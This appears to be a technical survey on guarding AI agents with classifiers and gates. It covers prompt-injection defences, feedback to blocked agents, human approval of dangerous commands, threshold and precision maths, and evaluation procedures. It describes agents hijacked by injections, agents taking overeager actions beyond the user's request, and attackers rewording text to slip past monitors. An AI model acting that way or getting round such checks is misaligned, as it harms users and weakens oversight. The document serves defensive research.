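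*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to tell an agent why its call was blocked. The gate checks the calls of customer-service agents against formal rules, such as a requirement that the customer has confirmed an exchange. In one set of runs, the agent learned only that the call hadn't run. In another, it also received the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The table combines the results for five small and medium-sized models.

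| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without a gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. The explanation clearly reduced pointless retries, but the two-point gain in completed tasks could be due to chance. The 9.1% isn't comparable with OpenAI's "more than half", because it counts only cases where the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the same action. Many refused actions should never go ahead.

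An agent may repeat a blocked call even after the guard explains why it was blocked. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that made the same blocked call several times and got the same explanation each time, because the guard's history left out the calls it had already blocked. MENTOR's own guard names an exact call it would allow, either a missing earlier step or a corrected version of the blocked call.

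Software can sometimes work out the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues searched for permitted versions of 252 calls that their gate had refused because of a wrong value, and found one for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search on recordings after the tests, so its benefit to a working agent is unknown.

### Feedback during an attack

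When an injection has hijacked the agent, the gate should stop the attacker's action and let the agent return to the user's task. Mou and colleagues tested their guard model, TS-Guard, in two setups. One ended the task when the guard detected a problem, and the other sent the guard's analysis to the agent, which then continued. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated attacks.

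| Test | Measure | No defence | End the task | Send feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attack success | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo | User's tasks completed | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| ASB, attack in a tool output | Attack success | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| ASB, attack in a tool output | User's tasks completed | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Feedback stopped nearly as many attacks as having the guard end the task, and with feedback the agent completed twice as many tasks on AgentDojo. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended tasks also ran Prompt Guard 2 on the input.

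With a smaller agent on ASB, feedback containing the full analysis cut attack success from 86.5% to 7.0%, while feedback containing only a safety rating cut it to 26.0%.

A guard's verdict can also show the agent explicitly that part of its plan is worth keeping. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard with three verdicts. "Proceed" runs the call, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" sends the plan back with an explanation, after which the guard checks the revised plan. The guard allows up to three attempts, but 93% of updates needed only one revision.

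On ASB, this cut the average attack success rate across four agents from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised average task completion from 28.5% to 68.6%. In the same tests, Mou and colleagues' system stopped more attacks, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent facing attacks in tool outputs completed 10.2% of tasks under their system and 81.3% under the new one. Mou and colleagues had found no such loss on ASB, but they used different agents, and Sun and colleagues changed some of the benchmark's settings. A developer should therefore test a feedback loop with the agent that will use it.

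The improvement also depended on training the guard. When Sun and colleagues used the same underlying model without their training, attack success was 5.5%, but the agents completed just 26.4% of tasks. The untrained guard tended to refuse plans that the agent could have repaired. Training it to ask for revisions let the agents complete many more tasks, but about twice as many attacks got through.

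Feedback has helped less with mistakes an agent makes without an attacker. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a desktop agent on 45 ordinary tasks in which an easy shortcut would cause harm. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. A guard could block an action and explain why, and it ended the task if two retries failed.

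The number of tasks completed unsafely fell from 17 to 15, and the number completed safely stayed at 28. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and ended another unsafe run, but it also ended a run that had been safe without it. The main problem seems to be that the guard didn't recognise the danger. It labelled only half of the actions from these tasks correctly, and an agent gets no feedback on calls the guard allows.

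### Do people catch what the classifier misses?

Anthropic reported in a March article that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in an August article it reported 97%. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a command is plainly dangerous.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and had them work in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Auto mode's 89% catch rate comes from the same 1,053 commands. The table compares the testers' decisions with auto mode's, using figures calculated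 from Anthropic's published totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If they had reviewed everything auto mode let through, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

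The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people are reliably good at catching them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared, so the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. Clearly dangerous commands are easy for a classifier to catch, but it does much worse when the danger depends on an unstated limit.

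Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

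### When people do better

People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action refused 60% of these overreaching actions.

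Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. In Anthropic's study, the dangerous command was a single prompt among many routine ones. These differences may explain much of the gap, although the actions in Yan's study were also milder. Some participants may have approved the $12 travel insurance because they wanted it.

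Showing people fewer prompts didn't make them stricter. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and left participants to decide on the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose "ask". When the assistant then asked, they approved 67%.

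Developers' accounts also suggest that they pay little attention when approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

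The approval prompt may contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" can do anything the script contains, even though a request to run it looks routine.

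People may engage more with a plan than with a command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of its permission requests. They may often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them. After a blocked call, the agent could therefore ask the user, "Which of these twelve branches should I delete from the shared server?" instead of showing a git command to approve.

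Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Claude Code also has some actions that it doesn't approve automatically in any mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists deleting critical folders and using any tool for which the user has written an "ask" rule. People may well judge one rare, important action better than the fiftieth prompt of the day, though none of these studies tested that directly.

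### What this implies for quarantine queues

None of these studies tested people who review quarantined text, so applying their results to a review queue is an inference. One important similarity is that a reviewer may release dozens of harmless emails for every real attack. The work differs in that a dedicated reviewer isn't in the middle of another task and knows that a classifier has already flagged each item.

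Suppose a gate holds 59 items a day, of which 57 are false alarms and 2 are real injections. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the injections, like Anthropic's testers, they would release at least one injection on 98% of days. If they caught 60%, like Yan's first group, they would release at least one on 64% of days. Holding text for a person is therefore probably much weaker protection than it looks, and sending more items to the queue could weaken it further. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents' actions. In its model, reviewers tire and the safest policy sends them only some of the risky actions, but the paper didn't test this on people.

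A developer who uses a quarantine queue shouldn't treat a reviewer's release as proof that the text is safe. The agent can still receive a warning with the released email, and the gate can check the tool calls that follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it notices them. A developer could test reviewers the same way by planting injections in the queue.

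It also recommends choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval. A user waiting for the assistant to pay an overdue invoice has a reason to release the email quickly. A colleague in accounts has less reason to hurry and can compare the account number with the one on file.

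## Setting the threshold and testing the gate

Each false alarm wastes the user's time or money or keeps a task from being finished, whatever the gate does with the flagged item. The right threshold depends on how many items a task contains, how rare attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does. These factors differ between products, so a developer can't choose a threshold from a classifier's published scores alone.

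### False alarms over a whole task

A classifier passes one harmless item with probability 1 − FPR. If its errors are independent, it passes n harmless items in a row with probability (1 − FPR)^n, so

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − FPR)^n

At an FPR of 1%, an agent that reads 30 harmless outputs has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, an agent that makes 100 harmless calls has a 33% chance of at least one.

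Liu counted both flagged outputs and blocked tasks, so his data can test the formula. AgentDojo had 339 harmless outputs in 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task, and τ-bench had 1,533 in 675 tasks, or about 2.3.

| Detector and benchmark | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by the formula | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70% | 59.8% |
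| Prompt Guard (first version), AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23% | 20.9% |

The formula overestimates the number of blocked tasks in every row, probably because false alarms cluster. A detector that flags one record because of its format tends to flag similar records in the same task, and a second false alarm in that task doesn't block another one. Differences in task length also lower the measured figure. The formula therefore gives a cautious estimate that the developer can use until it is possible to count blocked tasks directly.

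A developer can also calculate the false positive rate needed to keep blocked tasks below a chosen limit. To block at most 5% of tasks, the rate must be about 0.17% if a task has 30 harmless outputs, and about 0.026% if it has 200.

### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tool outputs in a month and 10 of them carry an injection. Its detector has 82% recall at a 1% false positive rate, roughly what the best one achieved on AgentDojo. The detector catches about 8 of the 10 injections and also flags about 1,000 harmless outputs, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real.

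The share of flagged items that are harmful is called precision. If π is the share of all items that are harmful,

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

With perfect recall, the gate would catch only two more attacks in this example, and precision would stay at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove 900 false alarms and raise precision to about 8%.

Published tests rarely show this problem because attacks make up so much of their data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked agents in tool-call records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One injection detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has 89% precision when one item in ten is an injection, but only 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in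 a thousand.

Two monitors can have nearly the same AUROC but very different false-alarm rates. Abbasi and colleagues ran the same monitoring prompt on two language models, using recorded AgentDojo sessions. The AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But with the prompt's own decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the Llama version would raise about nine false alarms for every correct one, and the Claude version about two.

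Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. At a 2% attack rate, one trained detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard cases that resemble attacks. An assistant that handles invoices will get more hard cases than one that checks the weather.

A developer can raise precision by checking fewer, riskier items, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for defences against impersonation. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 outputs come just before a payment and include 5 of the 10 injections. Checking only those outputs would catch about 4 injections and raise about 20 false alarms, a precision of 17%. The other 5 injections would go unchecked, which is acceptable only if they can do little harm.

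### What each error costs

Low precision can be worth accepting if false alarms are cheap. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the item costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and passing it costs p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed attack costs $500, a false alarm that ends the task costs the user $5 of time, and a false alarm that only makes the agent retry costs 5 cents.

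| Result of a false alarm | Cost | Flag when the probability of harm exceeds | Threshold on the classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task ends | $5.00 | 0.99% | 0.99 |
| The agent retries | $0.05 | 0.01% | 0.50 |

Retrying after a block takes little effort, so a gate that lets the agent continue can use a much lower threshold than one that ends the task. It can block more actions and still disrupt the user less.

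The last column is needed because a classifier's score is not the probability of harm in live traffic. Suppose the developer trained it on equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, and 95% of the items scoring 0.95 in that mix are attacks. If only 1 item in 10,000 is an attack in live use, an item with the same score has about a 0.2% chance of being one. That is high enough to flag the item if the agent can retry, but not if flagging it would end the task. Few classifiers have scores that match the actual share of attacks this closely, so the developer usually has to find the threshold by measurement.

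The rule also assumes that flagging an attack prevents the harm. If the response to a flag stops only a fraction r of attacks, C_FN should be multiplied by r. Suppose a gate holds email for reviewers who catch only 13.6% of attacks, the rate at which paid testers refused dangerous commands. If each delay costs $5, the probability of an attack needed to justify holding an email rises from 0.99% to 6.8%. A weaker review needs a higher threshold because each delay costs the same but prevents less harm.

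Blocking can also change what the agent does next, so Ray extends the rule with a term for the difference between the expected later losses from blocking and from allowing. He describes two systems with the same error rates and the same behaviour when no gate is running. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Blocking is worth less in the second system, but no test on recorded calls could distinguish the two.

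In a small mathematical model of retries, Ray also compared three kinds of gate that each kept unsafe episodes to 5%. The cost of intervention, in the model's own units, was 1.14 with a fixed threshold, 0.86 with a threshold that could change from step to step, and 0.55 with a gate that used the full history of the session. A real gate could also use that history, for example by treating a call more strictly after several refusals.

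### Adding a second stage

When a second classifier reviews only what the first one flags, the final FPR is the first classifier's FPR multiplied by the share of its false alarms that the second also flags. Recall multiplies in the same way, so the second classifier cannot recover an attack that the first one missed.

In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the reasoning stage cleared 95% of the fast filter's false alarms, cutting the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the synthetic data leaks that the fast filter had caught, which lowered recall on overeager actions from 93.4% to 83%.

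The value of this trade depends on how rare dangerous calls are. If there are 10 for every 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage removes 810 false alarms and releases about one dangerous call, so it is worth using if a miss costs less than about 780 false alarms. That limit is $3,900 if each false alarm costs $5, but only $39 if each costs 5 cents, which suggests that a gate with cheap retries should use the fast filter alone.

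But retries cause little disruption only while blocks are rare. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, a session with 200 harmless checked calls would average 17 false blocks. If errors are independent, about a quarter of such sessions would reach auto mode's limit of 20 refusals and be interrupted. The second stage prevents nearly all of these interruptions.

A weak second judge can undo a classifier's correct blocks. For *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran a small classifier on 10,007 shell commands and sent the ones it rated critical to a language model that also read the conversation.

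| Second stage | Harmless calls flagged | Malicious calls caught | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.35% | 100% | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.73% | 100% | 520 ms |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.73% | 99.94% | 658 ms |

The smallest judge has the lowest false-positive rate in the table, but it released two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. All the malicious calls contained the same command, so the 100% figures don't measure how well the gate would catch other attacks. Pallakonda and colleagues also tried sending the judge the calls that the classifier had given a milder "warning" rating. This change couldn't catch more malicious calls, because the classifier had already rated all of them critical, and it raised the false-positive rate to 4.45%.

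A judge can also seem to catch attacks when it has failed to return a usable verdict. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a test in which 18 calls reached a judge and only 6 got a usable verdict. The gate blocked the other 12 because it treated errors as refusals. Counting those blocks as catches would have overstated the judge's accuracy, and the same errors on harmless calls would have caused false alarms. A developer should log failures separately from verdicts.

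### What a small test can show

Auto mode's 17% miss rate on overeager actions corresponds to about 9 misses in 52, so the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The estimate that the second stage releases 11% of caught actions is also imprecise, because it rests on only five or six actions. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is much more precise because it comes from 10,000 calls. Its 95% interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%, or somewhat wider if false alarms cluster within sessions.

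A developer would need about 220 dangerous actions to estimate a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points. Real ones are hard to collect, which is why Anthropic had only 52. Synthetic ones are easier to produce, but a precise estimate from them doesn't show how closely they resemble real ones.

A result of zero misses can be especially misleading. Singh and Srinivasa calculate, at 95% confidence, that when no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate could still be as high as 78% after 2 attempts, 19% after 14 and 8% after 36. To show that it is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 attempts without a success.

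Repeating the same scenario doesn't give the developer 300 independent attempts. In one test set, a defence failed in 2 of 36 attack runs, and both failures came from the same scenario run twice. To get a confidence interval that accounts for this, the developer should resample whole scenarios or tasks instead of individual runs.

### Guarantees on the miss rate

Conformal calibration can set the threshold so that the gate is mathematically guaranteed to catch a chosen share of attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies this method to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. Its gate updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold.

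To set that threshold, the developer collects n attack conversations and marks where each one first succeeds. The developer then picks the most lenient threshold that stops at least γ × (n + 1) of them in time, where γ is the guaranteed share. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold has to stop 55 of 60 attacks, or all 15 if there are only 15.

With 15 attacks, the method can meet a 95% guarantee only by ending every conversation, because 0.95 × 16 is more than 15. That makes the product useless. To avoid this, a developer needs at least 19 attacks for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% one.

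The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms, which depend on how good the score is. Zhang and colleagues found no violations of the guarantee across 78 combinations of data, classifier and setting, but the rate of false alarms varied widely. When they allowed the gate to end 5% of harmless conversations, 3.4% of attacks succeeded on one dataset and 47.2% on another built from human attackers' prompts. A 90% guarantee on the second dataset would require ending many more than 5% of harmless conversations.

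The guarantee also requires new attacks to come from the same source as the calibration attacks. When the researchers calibrated on some jailbreak strategies and tested on others, it held in most cases but not all. It is therefore weakest against attackers who change their methods in response to the gate. The guarantee may work better for overeager actions, because nobody adapts them to get past the gate. With 52 recorded overeager actions, a 90% guarantee would require a threshold that caught at least 48. Auto mode's two stages together caught about 43.

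Ray's results show that such a guarantee can mean blocking many harmless instructions. He calibrated 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo, and when he allowed at most 5% misses, every judge's threshold blocked everything. This was partly because he had only 35 attacks and used half of them for each calibration, while any judge would need at least 19 to meet that limit without blocking everything. When he allowed up to 10% misses, the threshold still had to catch every attack in that half, and one of the better judges blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

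Ray also tested the guarantee by making one small change to the text the judge reads, without changing what the instructions asked for. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A guarantee calibrated on unaltered text wouldn't cover that increase.

### What no threshold can fix

Ray also asks which rules a gate could enforce if it never misjudged anything. A gate has to decide before each action and can't reverse it afterwards, so it can enforce only rules whose violation occurs at a definite step, such as a daily cap on payments to each recipient or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

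A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" by blocking payments. It has to decide on each payment before the confirmation would arrive, so it would block legitimate payments too. A developer could instead forbid a second payment until the first is confirmed, which the gate can check.

Many rules require judgement, such as a ban on emailing private information to strangers. For these, Ray applies a classic result from statistics. Given the information the gate receives, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate. No threshold, combination of classifiers or extra layer can get below that rate using the same information.

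In the invoice example, a classifier that doesn't know the printing company's account number can't tell a legitimate payment from a diverted one. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix this, but a list of known payees would.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines guardrails that score how strongly outside text influenced a tool call. An authorised call may also depend heavily on outside text, such as a payment based on an invoice. No threshold cleanly separated authorised calls from unauthorised ones. Some thresholds removed all the false alarms in the test but caught only a limited share of the unauthorised calls.

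A gate can therefore stop a type of violation only to the extent that its classifier can distinguish it from harmless activity. A classifier that scores well on jailbreaks may still fail to recognise an unauthorised deletion. Ray recommends setting two target error rates for the violation in question, such as a miss rate of at most 5% and a false-block rate of at most 10%.

### A test procedure

The following procedure works for both text classifiers and tool-call classifiers.

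1. **Replay harmless traffic from the agent itself.** Replaying known correct tool calls, as Liu did, gives outputs that are certain to be harmless. The developer should include difficult cases, such as invoices, set-up guides and deletions that the user explicitly requested. Whole tasks should then go into one of two sets, one for choosing the threshold and one for testing it.

2. **Fix a low FPR on the first set.** The developer can start from the share of tasks the product can afford to block and use the formula to find the FPR. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which presents a guard that can execute a call, ask the user or refuse, repeats its test with a threshold chosen on separate data and finds similar results. The guard's threshold affects only the choice between executing and asking, so a developer can change how often it interrupts the user without changing what it refuses.

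3. **Measure recall by attack type on the second set.** Jailbreaks, injections with different goals, overeager actions and malformed calls each need their own figure, with the number of examples and an interval. A combined score mostly reflects which attacks the developer happened to include.

4. **Run whole tasks with and without the gate, and count those it blocks.** Average costs can hide abandoned work. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a set of learned guardrails for coding agents raised the mean cost of a run by only 2.5%, but reviewers found that 55 of 300 runs had lost useful work. The developer should also check what actually happened, such as whether a file left the machine, since a log of blocked calls doesn't show what got through by another route.

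5. **Run the gate on live traffic without blocking first.** Engineers at Uber do this with a guardrail for customer-facing agents, which Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe. It let them find legitimate requests that their description of an agent's job had left out. People still need to label a sample of the results, because the share of items flagged doesn't show how many flags were correct. Since attacks are rare, a random sample will measure false alarms much better than misses. It also can't show how the agent reacts to a block, so the next step should be to switch on blocking for a small share of sessions.

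6. **Repeat the test after each change.** A new tool, prompt or model can change the harmless traffic as well as the attacks.

Real traffic can also change which classifier looks best. Pal and colleagues compared five models on harmless requests to one of Uber's agents. The fastest took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of those requests. They chose a model that took 95 milliseconds and approved 99% to 100%, although it let through 15% of a set of general attacks, more than any of the other four. They accepted those misses because the smaller models would have blocked too many customers, and the only other model with a similar approval rate was too slow.

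New tools can make a detector flag many more harmless sessions at the same threshold. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that reads the sequence of tool names in a session. It flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when all the tools were known and 73.7% when they hid every tool name. Training it with some names randomly hidden kept the rate between 5% and 7%, but the detector still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless sessions.

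As a shortcut for an agent in a new domain, they also reset the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions so that the detector raised alarms as often as before. A simpler detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions. The sequence detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27% when they assumed that 2% of the sessions were attacks. Resetting the threshold this way doesn't restore the old accuracy, so the developer needs new labelled examples that use the new tools.
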